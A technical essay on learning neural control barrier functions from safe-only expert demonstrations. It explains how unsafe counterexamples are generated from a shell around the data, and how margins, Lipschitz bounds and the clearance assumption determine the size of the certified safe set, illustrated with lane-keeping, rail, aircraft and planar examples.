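# Generating unsafe counterexamples for barrier functions when only safe demonstrations are available

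## What a barrier function needs and what safe demonstrations leave out

In control theory, a barrier function is a function of a system's state that marks out a region in which a controller can keep the system indefinitely. Engineers have used barrier functions to keep cars in their lanes, land a walking robot's feet on stepping stones and keep aircraft apart. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo worked out the exact condition under which a moving system never leaves a given set. Verification researchers rediscovered it in the 2000s under the name "barrier certificate". The present form, for systems with an input that a controller can choose, followed in the 2010s.

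For a simple system, an engineer can write a barrier function by hand. For a harder one, researchers often fit a neural network to examples, which normally must include both states labelled safe and states labelled unsafe. Safe examples are easy to collect, since anyone can record a competent driver. Unsafe ones require either crashes or a written rule that separates failure from success, and often neither is available. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give the example of tailgating, which drivers avoid even though nobody can easily write down where it begins. A researcher who has only safe recordings must invent the unsafe half of the training set, infer it from the demonstrator's behaviour, or replace it with an assumption.

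### A car in a lane

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment. The action u is whatever the controller gets to choose. Work on barrier functions mostly assumes dynamics of the form

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u

where x′ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the motion that happens anyway and g(x) describes how the action enters.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use the example of a car that holds a constant forward speed. Its state has four variables (sideways displacement, sideways velocity, heading error and rate of turning), and the action is the steering angle. The safety rule is that the car may stray at most 3 feet, about 0.9 m, to either side of the centre, because a US lane is 12 feet wide and a typical car is 6. Two state variables are enough here, displacement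 y and sideways velocity v, with sideways acceleration u as the action. Then y′ = v and v′ = u, so f(x) = (v, 0) and g(x) = (0, 1). Suppose that grip and comfort limit u to 2 m/s² in either direction.

The rule alone makes a poor barrier function. A car 0.7 m to the right of the centre and drifting right at 1 m/s is still in its lane, but it needs 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m to stop drifting, and 0.95 is more than 0.9. No steering saves it. Ames and colleagues therefore subtract the stopping distance from the room that is left. For a car drifting right, this gives

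h(x) = 0.9 − y − v²/4

with a mirror image for a car drifting left. The doomed car has h = −0.05. At the same place with a drift of 0.8 m/s, h is 0.04, and full counter-steering still keeps the car in the lane.

### The derivative condition and the safety filter

In general, a barrier function h must be at least zero on the set to be certified, and at each state there some allowed action u must satisfy the derivative condition:

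∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under u, with ∇h the gradient of h. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, most often just a positive constant times h. In that case h can lose at most a fixed fraction of its value per unit of time, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), and a value that starts at or above zero never drops below it. The set where h ≥ 0 is then forward invariant, meaning that the system, suitably controlled, never leaves it once inside. (The sign is a convention. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, make h negative on the safe side.)

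For the drifting car, h′ = −v(1 + u/2). Full counter-steering, u = −2, makes h′ zero, so some action always satisfies the condition where h ≥ 0. The lane rule alone, h = 0.9 − y, would not work because its derivative, −v, does not contain the action. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) states the general requirement that the action must appear in the first derivative of h for the condition to constrain it.

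A safety filter puts the condition to use. It sits between the machine and a reference controller, which pursues the task without regard to safety, and at every instant it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² over allowed u, subject to the derivative condition

The objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear, so this is a quadratic program. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) still uses the filter in this form. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) state in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* that such a program can be solved about a thousand times per second.

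For the car at y = 0.5 and v = 0.8, where h = 0.24, setting α to 1 per second gives the condition u ≤ −1.4. The filter replaces a proposal of no steering with −1.4 but leaves a proposal of −1.6 unchanged. Raising α to 5 loosens the condition to u ≤ 1, which allows no steering, so a larger α makes the filter intervene later.

The filter guarantees that the system stays where h ≥ 0, but whether those states are safe depends on how h was constructed.

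### The three-term loss, and what happens without its middle term

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, start from recordings of a safe expert, in the form of pairs (x, u) of states and the actions taken there, and from known dynamics. For neural networks they minimise a loss which, apart from a penalty on large parameters, reads

L = w₁ Σ [m₁ − h(x)]₊ + w₂ Σ [m₂ + h(z)]₊ + w₃ Σ [m₃ − ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) − α(h(x))]₊

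Here [a]₊ is a when a is positive and zero otherwise, the w's are weights, and the m's are small positive margins by which each inequality must hold. The first sum runs over demonstrated states and is zero when h is at least m₁ at all of them. The second runs over unsafe points z and is zero when h is at most −m₂ at all of them. The third applies the derivative condition to the demonstrated pairs. Only one allowed action has to satisfy this condition at each state, and the third sum checks the expert's action.

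*Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) trained barrier functions on three loss terms of the same kind, and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) still does. Castañeda and colleagues and Yang and Sibai use nearly the loss above and differ from Robey and colleagues mainly in where they get the points z. Dawson and colleagues warn that even zero loss on the samples is only statistical evidence that h is valid. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) adds that a small error near the edge can flip the sign of h, so that an unsafe state is classified as safe.

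Safe demonstrations supply no unsafe points z, so the second sum drops out of the loss. A positive constant h(x) = c can then achieve zero loss while classifying every state as safe. The first sum vanishes when c ≥ m₁. The gradient of a constant is zero, so the derivative condition with its margin reduces to α(c) ≥ m₃, which holds when c is large enough. In a two-dimensional test by Robey and colleagues, the margins were m₁ = 0.1 and m₃ = 0.01, with α(h) = h, so the constant h(x) = 0.1 would have given zero loss without unsafe points.

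This constant h is a valid barrier function, because the set on which it is non-negative is the whole state space, which no system ever leaves. But it is useless as a safety certificate. In the filter, the constraint becomes 0 ≥ −α(c), which holds for every action, so the filter lets through whatever the reference controller proposes, including a turn into the ditch.

Training could also plausibly reach the constant or something close to it, because any function that stays high and fairly flat over the demonstrations fits just as well, whatever it does elsewhere. The penalty on large parameters does not prevent this, since a network can output a constant with every parameter but one at zero. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) reports a related shortcut even when unsafe samples are present, in which training could lower its loss by shaping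 the function so that no sample fell in the band where the loss tests the derivative condition.

Once the unsafe term is restored, a constant h = c no longer works, because c would have to be at least m₁ and at most −m₂. The unsafe points force h to cross zero, and their position largely determines where it crosses. The loss is computed the same way whether an unsafe point z comes from a real crash or was made up.

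### Why a state may be missing from the recordings

A researcher who has to generate unsafe examples would naturally look among the states the demonstrator never visited, but many of those states may be safe.

The true safe set, S, contains every state that breaks no safety rule, written or unwritten. For the car, these are the states with y between −0.9 and 0.9, at any drift speed. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that limits on the action make a breach unavoidable from some states in such a set. The states from which some course of action avoids a breach forever make up the largest forward invariant set within S, which Derajić calls the maximal safe set. The car at 0.7 m with a 1 m/s drift is in S but outside the maximal safe set. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026) notes that a barrier function whose certified states all lie in S cannot validly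 certify any state outside the maximal safe set. The demonstrated region, D, consists of small balls around the recorded states and may cover only a small part of either set. For example, careful drivers might never stray more than 0.3 m from the centre or drift faster than 0.2 m/s.

Every state in a safe demonstration must belong to the maximal safe set, the states from which the system can still avoid failure. Castañeda and colleagues therefore require that the recordings contain no state from which failure is inevitable, even if it has not happened yet. A recording that ends a tenth of a second before a car crosses a line it must not cross shows no violation, but it would still cause states in which the crossing is unavoidable to be labeled safe.

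A state may be missing from D because it is dangerous, such as having two wheels in the ditch. It may also be missing because it is useless for the task. A driver could stay 0.6 m to the right of the centre for miles without harm, but has no reason to. Or the state may not have been sampled, for example because ten hours of recording happened not to include a gust of wind that pushes the car sideways at 0.5 m/s.

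Recordings of safe driving cannot show whether drivers avoid part of a road because it is unsafe or only out of habit. For example, two roads might have identical markings, but the strip between 0.4 and 0.9 m right of the centre is clean asphalt on one and full of wheel-breaking potholes on the other. Drivers stay within 0.3 m of the centre on both roads, out of habit on the first and to avoid the potholes on the second. The two data sets are the same but the correct barrier functions differ, so any procedure that uses only the recordings must be wrong on at least one of the roads. More recordings do not help if the drivers keep to their habits. The procedure also needs other information, such as what the drivers were trying to do or how much room they like to leave.

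Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, ask how to define safety from positive demonstrations alone. Their training rule counts the expert's states as safe and the learner's own states as unsafe, which they describe as a simplifying assumption. In their first experiment, a simulated car drives to a goal in an arena without obstacles, and "unsafe" means absent from the expert's data. The experiment is a fair test of whether the learned boundary follows the data, but with nothing to hit, it can't test whether the boundary follows danger.

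### Two ways to be wrong

A false safe error is an unsafe state inside the learned safe set C, the set where the fitted h is at least zero. Unsafe states here include those that break a rule and those from which a breach is unavoidable. With such an error, the system can fail even while the filter is running. If h is well above zero over the potholes, the filter does not intervene and the car drives into them.

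A false unsafe error is a safe state left outside C. It reduces performance because the filter overrides harmless actions, so the machine takes a detour or never reaches its goal. Dawson and colleagues describe deadlock, in which no safe direction leads closer to the goal. False unsafe states that block the way can cause deadlock where the real surroundings would not. If the machine starts in a false unsafe state, the filter pushes it towards C, because that is the effect of any action that satisfies the derivative condition from outside C.

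Safe demonstrations give some protection against false unsafe errors, because the first term of the loss penalises a negative h at any state the expert visited. They give no protection against false safe errors, and an h that is a positive constant classifies every unsafe state as safe.

Both problems appear in Yang and Sibai's tests of a filter trained with the outermost demonstrated states relabelled as unsafe. A simple robot that had to get past a round obstacle never collided, but it reached its goal in only 9.8% of runs, against 86.2% for a filter trained on the true labels. A car with fixed speed and limited steering collided in 69.3% of runs, against 0.3% with the true labels. Collision counts do not show which states the function misclassified, and a filter can also fail because no allowed action meets its condition, but differences this large are hard to attribute to anything except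 the labels.

### Where the unsafe points can come from

Every method for filling the gap relies on a guess about why the demonstrator did not visit some states. Robey and colleagues place points in a thin layer around the demonstrated region and label them unsafe. A follow-up by the same group relabels existing points at the edge of the data as unsafe instead of adding new ones. Castañeda and colleagues pick actions that the demonstrator was unlikely to take, simulate each for one time step, and label the resulting state unsafe. One-class methods, which learn the extent of a class from its members alone, draw the boundary where the demonstrations become sparse. Yang and Sibai compare the demonstrations with the trajectories of a known reference controller and treat states as unsafe if the controller enters them but the expert avoided them.

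## Labelling a shell around the demonstrations as unsafe

Robey and colleagues label a thin layer of points around the demonstrations as unsafe. This method requires no recorded crashes and, in theory, no written safety rule. However, it makes an assumption about how far the expert stayed from danger, which safe demonstrations cannot confirm.

### Building the two sets

The construction starts from the recorded pairs of states and actions, which need not form whole trajectories, and has four steps:

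1. Draw a ball of radius ε around each recorded state, containing every state within distance ε of it.
2. Join the balls and leave off the outer edge. The result is the demonstrated region D.
3. Add a layer of width σ around D. This is the shell N, and a state belongs to it when its nearest recorded state is between ε and ε + σ away.
4. Pick points in N, on a regular grid or at random, and label all of them unsafe.

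In the lane example, suppose the careful drivers' recorded states densely fill the range up to 0.3 m from the centre and up to 0.2 m/s of drift. Let ε = σ = 0.05, and let the distance between two states be the larger of their differences in position and drift, so that the "balls" are squares. D then reaches almost to 0.35 m and 0.25 m/s, and N is a frame around it that ends at 0.40 m and 0.30 m/s. A grid with 0.01 spacing puts 1,560 points in the frame.

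On the road with clean asphalt, all 1,560 unsafe labels are wrong. Even at the worst corner of the frame, where the car is 0.40 m off centre and drifting outwards at 0.30 m/s, it can stop drifting with almost half a metre to spare. A filter trained on these labels would hold the car within 0.35 m of the lane centre, although the lane allows 0.9 m. On the other road, where potholes begin 0.4 m to the right, the same filter would protect the wheels from damage.

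The distance in the example treats a displacement of 0.05 m and a drift of 0.05 m/s as equal. If the researcher switched the drift to centimetres per second, D would change shape. Someone has to decide how much drift is equivalent to a metre of displacement, because the recordings don't determine it.

### Why the labels need no actions

The loss requires only that h be negative at points in N. It tests the derivative condition, which is the only part that involves an action, at the recorded states alone. A computer can therefore generate a point in the shell from coordinates alone. Lindemann, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data*, use the same construction for systems whose state can also jump, and note that collecting unsafe data this way "does not require visiting unsafe states".

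If training succeeds and h is negative throughout N, including between the sampled points, a system that starts in C cannot leave D. Its state changes continuously, so it would have to pass through the shell, where h is negative, but the filter keeps h at or above zero. Ensuring that h is negative between the sampled points requires further conditions on the margins and on how steep h is.

For this reason, Robey and colleagues consider only states in D or N when defining the learned safe set C, so C lies inside D. The values of h farther away don't matter. A network may well output a positive value for a car in the middle of a field, but the car cannot reach the field without crossing the shell. In theory, the shell can have any positive width σ, provided it has no gaps. However, a bouncing ball's velocity reverses instantly, so its state can jump over a thin shell. For such systems, Lindemann,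 Hu and colleagues also require h to be at least zero immediately after each jump.

### The clearance assumption

So far the argument shows that the system stays near the recordings. That makes it safe only under the clearance assumption that no state within ε of a demonstrated state breaks a safety rule (D ⊆ S).

Robey and colleagues state the assumption openly and say it is easy to meet by adjusting ε or leaving out recorded states that lie close to the edge of S. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) repeat the advice in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*. The advice works for someone who can measure the distance from each recorded state to the edge of S. If the rule is 0.9 m and a driver once strayed to 0.87 m, either ε must be at most 0.03 m or that state must be left out. But a researcher with no written rule does not know which states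 to leave out or how small to make ε.

In a one-dimensional example, a robot moves along a rail, and its action is its velocity, so it can stop at once. The demonstrator has visited positions from 0 to 1 m, with one recorded state every 0.02 m. An obstacle unknown to the researcher begins at 1.05 m and is at least 0.1 m deep. The shell is 0.02 m wide.

| | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| D ends at | 1.02 m | 1.10 m |
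| Shell at that end | 1.02 to 1.04 m | 1.10 to 1.12 m |
| True "unsafe" labels there | none | all |
| Length of obstacle that C may contain | none | up to 0.05 m |

With the small radius, the robot is safe even though every label at this end is false. With the large radius every label is true, but the robot may hit the obstacle because there are no training points between 1.00 and 1.10 m, and h can cross zero anywhere in that gap. If h crosses at 1.03 m, the robot is safe by luck. If it crosses at 1.08 m, C contains 3 cm of obstacle and the filter will let the robot drive into it. Checking whether the artificial labels are correct is therefore a poor test of the method, because safety depends on whether D contains anything unsafe.

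The recordings would be the same if the obstacle began at 1.01 m, and then ε = 0.02 would also be too large. For any positive ε the researcher picks, the data are compatible with an obstacle closer than ε.

A very small ε does not work either, because the recorded states are 0.02 m apart and the balls overlap only if ε is more than 0.01 m. Below that, D splits into 51 separate balls, each with its own unsafe shell, and the filter would not let the robot move from one to the next. If the recorded states were 0.125 m apart, no value of ε would work, because ε would have to be more than 0.06 m to keep D in one piece, and the last ball would then reach past 1.05 m.

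ε has to be chosen from knowledge about the demonstrator. Vishwakarma and colleagues interpret the balls that Robey and colleagues use as implying that the expert keeps some minimum distance from the unsafe boundary. Sometimes a person can confirm this, for example when a company has told its test drivers to stay at least half a metre from any kerb and has measured that they did.

Skilled demonstrators may still come close to unsafe states, as a racing driver does when using the whole width of the track. Yang and Sibai generated their demonstrations with controllers that run behind a correct safety filter. Such a controller departs from its task only when the filter forces it to, so it can travel along the edge of the set that the filter protects. For data like these, the assumption may fail at almost any useful ε.

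I think labelling the shell unsafe is defensible if the label means "not certified" rather than "dangerous". The expert's actions are evidence that the derivative condition can hold near the recorded states, and there is no such evidence further out. A cautious engineer might want a shell even when the safety rule is known. But this reading of the label doesn't help with clearance, because the doubtful states are in D, between the last recorded state and the start of the shell.

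Because of this caution, the learned set can never be larger than D. If the demonstrations cover only one of several good ways to do a task, the filter blocks the others. Vishwakarma and colleagues report a similar weakness in their own method, which can wrongly suppress safe behaviour that is rare in the data. Since ε controls both kinds of error, increasing it allows some of the blocked safe behaviour but risks including an obstacle in the set.

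### How many points the shell needs

The samples must be dense enough that every part of the shell is close to one. Robey and colleagues estimate that this requires on the order of (r/ε)^d samples, where r is the diameter of the set to be covered, ε is now the spacing of the samples and d is the number of state variables.

A spacing of a tenth of the diameter gives 100 points in two dimensions and a million in six. A spacing of a fiftieth gives 2,500 and 15.6 billion.

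In high dimensions, covering even a thin shell can take more points than covering the region it surrounds. In two dimensions, a block of 10 by 10 cells has 100 cells, and a layer one cell thick around it has 44. In six dimensions, a block 10 cells wide along each dimension has a million cells, and the layer has almost two million.

The simplest way to find points in the shell is to draw random points from a large box and keep those whose nearest recorded state is between ε and ε + σ away, but few points qualify when the state has many dimensions. Suppose the recordings are a single straight trajectory through the middle of a box with sides of length 1, and ε and σ are both 0.05. One random point in ten lands in the shell in two dimensions, but only about one in 20,000 does in six.

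Robey and colleagues call the exponential growth undesirable, but add that in practice demonstrations narrow the search to the part of the state space where desirable behaviour takes place. In six dimensions, halving the diameter of that region divides the number of points needed by 64, but halving the spacing multiplies it by 64. A small ε also requires densely spaced recorded states, which, unlike the shell samples, take a demonstrator's time. Recording a million states at ten per second takes 28 hours, and recording 15.6 billion takes about 50 years.

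The bouncing-ball example of Lindemann, Hu and colleagues shows the drawbacks at their smallest. The state has two variables, height and velocity, and the speed must not exceed 2. They used 5,000 safe states and a grid of 4,560 unsafe ones along the edge of the shell, so nearly half of the labelled states were artificial. In simulation, the ball stayed inside the learned set, and the control was somewhat more conservative than with a barrier function derived by hand. Because they had specified the speed limit themselves and placed the safe states along it, they could also check the clearance.

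Yang and Sibai say that uniform sampling near the boundary is often inefficient, especially in high-dimensional state spaces. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues themselves say that efficient sampling from the shell is not possible in general, and they switched to relabelling recorded states at the edge of the data.

### Regions that the demonstrations encircle

If drivers do laps around the middle of an empty car park, their recorded positions form a ring. The shell runs along the ring's inner edge as well as its outer one, so the construction labels a strip of empty tarmac inside the ring as unsafe. The rest of the middle gets no labels, but it cannot belong to C either, because it lies outside both D and N. The filter would therefore make a car go around the middle even when it could safely drive straight across.

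Robey and colleagues call it "perhaps counter-intuitive" to put artificial unsafe samples in a region that is clearly safe. In their planar test, the points labelled unsafe likewise include a small circle around a centre that the safety rule permits.

The remedy is to exempt a region from the labelling if it lies in S and outside C, and if every continuous path from it to a state outside S passes through C. The system is safe in such a region because the region is part of S. To leave S, the system would first have to enter C, where the filter keeps it from leaving S. A barrier function with this extension is called a control barrier filter because C filters every path from the exempt region out of S.

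The logic is sound, but the first requirement is that the whole region lie in S. If the drivers were circling a statue, the middle would not qualify, because a car there could hit the statue without ever passing through C. As with the clean and potholed roads, the recordings could be the same with or without the statue, so the remedy helps only if another source, such as a map or direct observation, shows what is in the middle.

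The second requirement becomes harder to meet as the number of state variables grows. A closed loop separates inside from outside in two dimensions but encloses nothing in three. If the state includes the car's speed and the drivers always did their laps at 5 m/s, a car in the middle could cross the ring at 15 m/s. Its position would match the recordings, but its state would be far outside C. The exemption would hold only if C covered the ring at every speed the car could have.

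### The test with two aircraft

In the largest test by Robey and colleagues, two simulated aircraft must stay at least 0.5 units apart while each flies to a target on the far side. The state has six variables, two position coordinates and a heading for each aircraft. The controller chooses the speed and turn rate of both aircraft. Neither can stop and wait, because the lowest allowed speed is 0.1.

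The demonstrations came from two sources. The first was an automatic planner combined with a barrier function that other researchers had derived by hand for this problem. It flew the aircraft from 400 random safe starting states, and each run ended once they were well apart. For the second, the researchers built a browser-based simulator in which people steered both aircraft without help from a controller. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on each data set.

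The aircraft then started facing each other at various places on a circle of radius 1, where the planner alone would have made them collide. Both learned functions prevented a collision from every start. The hand-derived function also prevented collisions but let the aircraft pass closer together, which suggests that the learned functions were more cautious than necessary. The result with human data is encouraging because people fly less regularly than a planner, and there is no formula for how they fly.

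But the researchers drew the unsafe samples uniformly from all states in which the aircraft were less than 0.55 apart, which is 1.1 times the required separation, rather than from a shell around the flights. They drew extra safe samples too, from states with the aircraft between 1.5 and 2.5 apart. Both sets of labels rest on the written separation rule, which also made sampling easy because the distance between two aircraft takes one line to check, even in six dimensions. In the shorter conference version of the paper, Robey and colleagues say only that they sampled safe and unsafe states uniformly, so a reader could easily miss how the unsafe samples were chosen.

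The rule also settled the problem of the hole. The flights, plotted as the position of one aircraft relative to the other, form a ring around a disc that no flight enters. This disc is the collision zone. The region outside the ring needs no unsafe labels, because aircraft that far apart cannot collide without first coming close. In the car park, the outside needed unsafe labels and the hole did not. Someone who had only the flights, and who assumed the disc was safe because it was empty, would have certified states where the aircraft collide.

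The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network can learn a working barrier function from human flights when the location of the danger is known. It does not test labels that come from demonstrations alone. Testing those would require building D and N from the flights without using the 0.5 figure, training on those labels, and counting how many states with the aircraft less than 0.5 apart fall inside C.

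## How margins and smoothness set the size of the learned set

The shell keeps the system near the demonstrations only if h is negative everywhere in the shell, but training tests h only at the sampled points. Between samples, h could rise above zero and leave a gap through which the system could escape from D. Robey and colleagues rule out such gaps by limiting how steep h can be. This limit also makes the learned safe set C stop short of the edge of D, because h can fall from positive to negative only over some distance.

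### What a label settles about the points around it

A Lipschitz constant L bounds the steepness of h, so the values of h at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. The loss, which has margins m₁ and m₂, trains h to satisfy h ≥ m₁ at points labeled safe and h ≤ −m₂ at points labeled unsafe.

At a distance r from a shell sample, h is at most −m₂ + Lr, which is negative when r is less than m₂/L. So h is negative inside a ball of radius m₂/L around each sample. If every point of the shell is within ε̄ of a sample, and ε̄ is less than m₂/L, these balls cover the shell and h is negative on all of it.

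The same argument works for a state x labeled safe. At distance r from x, h is at least m₁ − Lr, which is nonnegative when r ≤ m₁/L. So if the balls that make up D have radius ε ≤ m₁/L, h is nonnegative on the whole ball around x.

Both arguments use the slope of h only within one ball, so h may be steep in one place and gentle in another, provided the samples are dense enough where it is steep.

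### Why the labels clash at the edge

If every recorded state keeps its safe label, the two results contradict each other. A point on the edge of D is exactly ε from some recorded state, so h must be at least zero there. But the point also belongs to the shell, where h must be negative. Robey and colleagues write only that the requirements may be incompatible. That is accurate if h has to reach m₁ only at the recorded states themselves, but the contradiction is certain once the balls around all of them must lie in C.

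In the example of the robot on a rail, the last recorded state is at 1.00 m, ε is 0.02 m, and the shell runs from 1.02 to 1.04 m. Suppose the shell samples are 0.01 m apart, so that ε̄ is 0.005 m, and both margins are 0.1. The slope of h can then be at most 0.1/0.02 = 5 per metre on the safe side and must be below 0.1/0.005 = 20 per metre in the shell. But h has to fall from 0.1 at 1.00 m to −0.1 at 1.02 m, which requires a slope of 10 per metre, twice the safe-side limit.

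Robey and colleagues resolve this by dropping the safe label from every recorded state closer than (m₁ + m₂)/L to a shell sample. This distance is the sum of the two radii above, so the balls where h must be at least zero no longer overlap the balls where it must be negative. h may take either sign at a state that loses its safe label, but the state still counts towards D and the derivative condition still applies there.

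On the rail, with L = 5, the buffer is 0.2/5 = 0.04 m, so the state at 1.00 m loses its label and the one at 0.98 m keeps it. If h falls in a straight line from 0.1 at 0.98 m to −0.1 at 1.02 m, its slope has magnitude 5 and it crosses zero at 1.00 m, so C ends 2 cm before D does. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues note that, in general, the buffer permits a smoother h but makes the safe set smaller.

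The buffer has a minimum width. Since ε ≤ m₁/L and ε̄ < m₂/L, adding the two gives

ε + ε̄ < (m₁ + m₂)/L

so the buffer is always wider than the ball radius and the shell spacing together. Every recorded state whose ball touches the edge of D is within ε + ε̄ of a shell sample, and therefore loses its safe label.

When the demonstrations consist of a single path through a state space of two or more dimensions, D is a tube of radius ε, and every recorded state is only ε from its surface. All the recorded states therefore lose their safe labels, and nothing guarantees that C contains any state. The recordings have to fill a region several ε thick in every direction, including directions a demonstrator would not think to explore. If drivers always take a bend at exactly 50 km/h, their data have no thickness in speed, however much they vary their position in the lane.

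### Margins matter only relative to slope

Reducing the margins in the loss cannot narrow the buffer. Halving h and all three margins also halves the slope, so m₁/L and m₂/L stay the same, and h is zero in the same places. Both sides of the derivative condition also halve if α is a constant times h. (If α were the cube of h, the right side would shrink to an eighth.) Smaller margins thus permit only a proportionally flatter h, and the minimum width of the buffer falls only when the samples get denser.

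In practice the scale can still affect training. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) use the same freedom for Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system settles near a target. They warn that a very low slope limit makes the network harder to train, because it flattens the network until its gradients almost vanish.

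The way the total is divided between m₁ and m₂ does change the size of C. Adding a positive constant to a finished h moves its zero line outwards. It also makes the derivative condition easier to satisfy, because α(h) rises while the gradient stays the same. Only the shell limits how far h can be raised, because the margin remaining there must stay above Lε̄.

On the rail, the shell needs a margin of just over 5 × 0.005 = 0.025, and it has 0.1. Raising h by 0.07 leaves 0.03, which is enough, and moves the end of C from 1.00 to 1.014 m. Any unsafe margin beyond Lε̄ makes C smaller and isn't needed to prove that C stays inside D, though some extra may be worth keeping if L is uncertain.

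### Which inclusions the theory proves

Let D̄ be the union of the ε-balls around the states that keep their safe labels. If the trained h meets all the conditions, Robey and colleagues obtain a chain of four sets:

D̄ ⊆ C ⊂ D ⊆ S

The first inclusion follows from the covering argument for safe labels. It gives C a minimum size, since C contains the balls around the states far enough from the shell. The second follows from the covering argument for the shell and gives C a maximum size.

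The third inclusion, D ⊆ S, is the clearance assumption, and no margin or slope affects whether it holds. The buffer pulls C back from the edge of D, so it can exclude a small unsafe region there by chance, but its width depends on the density of the samples, not on where the unsafe states are.

### A ring in the plane

Robey and colleagues worked through all the conditions in a system with two state variables and two actions:

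x₁′ = −x₁ + (x₁² + 1)u₁
x₂′ = −x₂ + (x₂² + 1)u₂

The safety rule is that neither x₁ nor x₂ may exceed 1. The demonstrations came from an automatic controller with a correct safety filter. It drove the state around three circles centred on the origin, with radii of 0.267, 0.300 and 0.333, giving 80 recorded points on each. It also moved the state inwards from a radius of 0.467 and outwards from 0.133, at many angles. These recordings make D a ring with an inner radius of about 0.133 and an outer radius of about 0.467. Only the points on the three circles were labelled safe, and the unsafe samples lay on two more circles, with radii of 0.1 and 0.5.

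The ball radius ε was 0.01666 and the shell spacing ε̄ was 0.0333. The margins were 0.1 for safe labels, 0.3 for unsafe ones and 0.01 for the derivative condition. The slope of h may therefore be at most 0.1/0.01666, or about 6, near the safe labels, and must be below 0.3/0.0333, or about 9, near the shell samples. With the stricter limit of 6, the buffer has to be (0.1 + 0.3)/6 ≈ 0.067 wide, which is more than the minimum of ε + ε̄ = 0.05.

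For h, the researchers used a weighted sum of 200 cosine waves and found the weights with a convex solver. The learned safe set was a ring with radii of about 0.233 and 0.4. Its share of the area of D is

(0.4² − 0.233²) / (0.467² − 0.133²) ≈ 53%

The theory guaranteed less than that. D̄ lies between radii of 0.25 and 0.35, which is at most 30% of D.

Some of the lost area was avoidable. The gap between the outermost safe labels and the shell samples was 0.167, 2.5 times the buffer the formula requires. The unsafe margin was also larger than necessary. If h falls off roughly like a parabola on either side of the middle circle, its slope at the shell samples is about 4, and a margin of about 0.14 is enough there. Raising h by 0.1 would then widen C to radii of about 0.159 and 0.441, or 85% of D.

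C is, however, small compared with the true safe set, S. S has no boundary to the left or below, so its area is infinite and C covers almost none of it. Even within the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1, C covers only 8%. If both actions are zero, each variable decays towards zero, so the system can stay in S forever from any state in S. Every unsafe label in the experiment is therefore false. Without intervention, the system would come to rest at the origin, which is in the middle of the hole that the labels exclude, so the filter has to keep acting to hold the system away from it.

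In simulation, a filter using the learned h was applied to a controller designed to follow circles of various radii. On the circle of radius 0.3, which lies inside C, the system copied the expert. On the others it converged to C, even from starting points well outside D. Robey and colleagues suggest that the smoothness conditions allowed h to generalise far beyond the data. Convergence from outside D is useful, but the proof doesn't guarantee it because it covers no state there. Converging to C also makes the system leave harmless paths, since every circle with a radius below 1 obeys the safety rule.

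### The buffer in many dimensions

A ring in the plane is a mild case, because the share of a region's volume near its surface grows with the number of state variables. If D is a ball in d dimensions and the buffer removes an outer layer one tenth of the radius thick, 0.9^d of the volume remains.

| State variables | Volume left by a buffer of 10% of the radius | Buffer that would leave 81% |
|---|---|---|
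| 2 | 81% | 10% of the radius |
| 6 | 53% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 1.0% |

The buffer is wider than ε + ε̄, so ε would have to be less than a hundredth of the radius to keep 81% of the volume in twenty dimensions. Covering a set of diameter r takes an estimated (r/ε)^d samples, which is about 10^46 at that spacing.

Volume overstates the practical loss when the system seldom visits the outer layer of D. But real demonstrations usually form rings, tubes and sheets rather than filled balls, and these shapes lose a larger share of their volume to a buffer of the same width.

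### How to find out how steep h is

The buffer depends on L, which is a property of the trained function and so cannot be measured until training has finished. Robey and colleagues therefore guess the constants, train the function, measure its slopes and check the conditions. If the conditions fail, they adjust the guesses and repeat. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues stop this loop when the conditions hold "satisfactorily", and add that meeting all of them may be impossible in practice. If some conditions remain unmet, the chain of inclusions can still guide the choice of data and margins, but it proves nothing about the trained function.

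L is easy to bound for a sum of cosine waves. No cosine is steeper than its frequency, so L is at most a known multiple of the length of the weight vector. For the settings of the planar test, the formula gives a multiple of about 2.2, with 99% probability over the random choice of frequencies. A similar formula bounds how fast the gradient changes.

Computing L exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for every network. The simplest upper bound is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. For three layers that each stretch by up to 5, the bound is 125, but the network's steepest slope may be far lower because the layers seldom stretch the same direction at the same point.

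A loose bound on the slope of h shrinks the learned set. Suppose the bound is k times the true steepest slope. The proof works only if the bound meets the limits m₁/ε and m₂/ε̄, so the true slope must be k times lower than it would need to be with an exact bound, and h needs a buffer wider than k(ε + ε̄). In the planar ring, the middle circle is 0.2 from the shell samples and ε + ε̄ is 0.05. A bound four times too high would require a buffer wider than 0.2, which would leave no room for any safe label.

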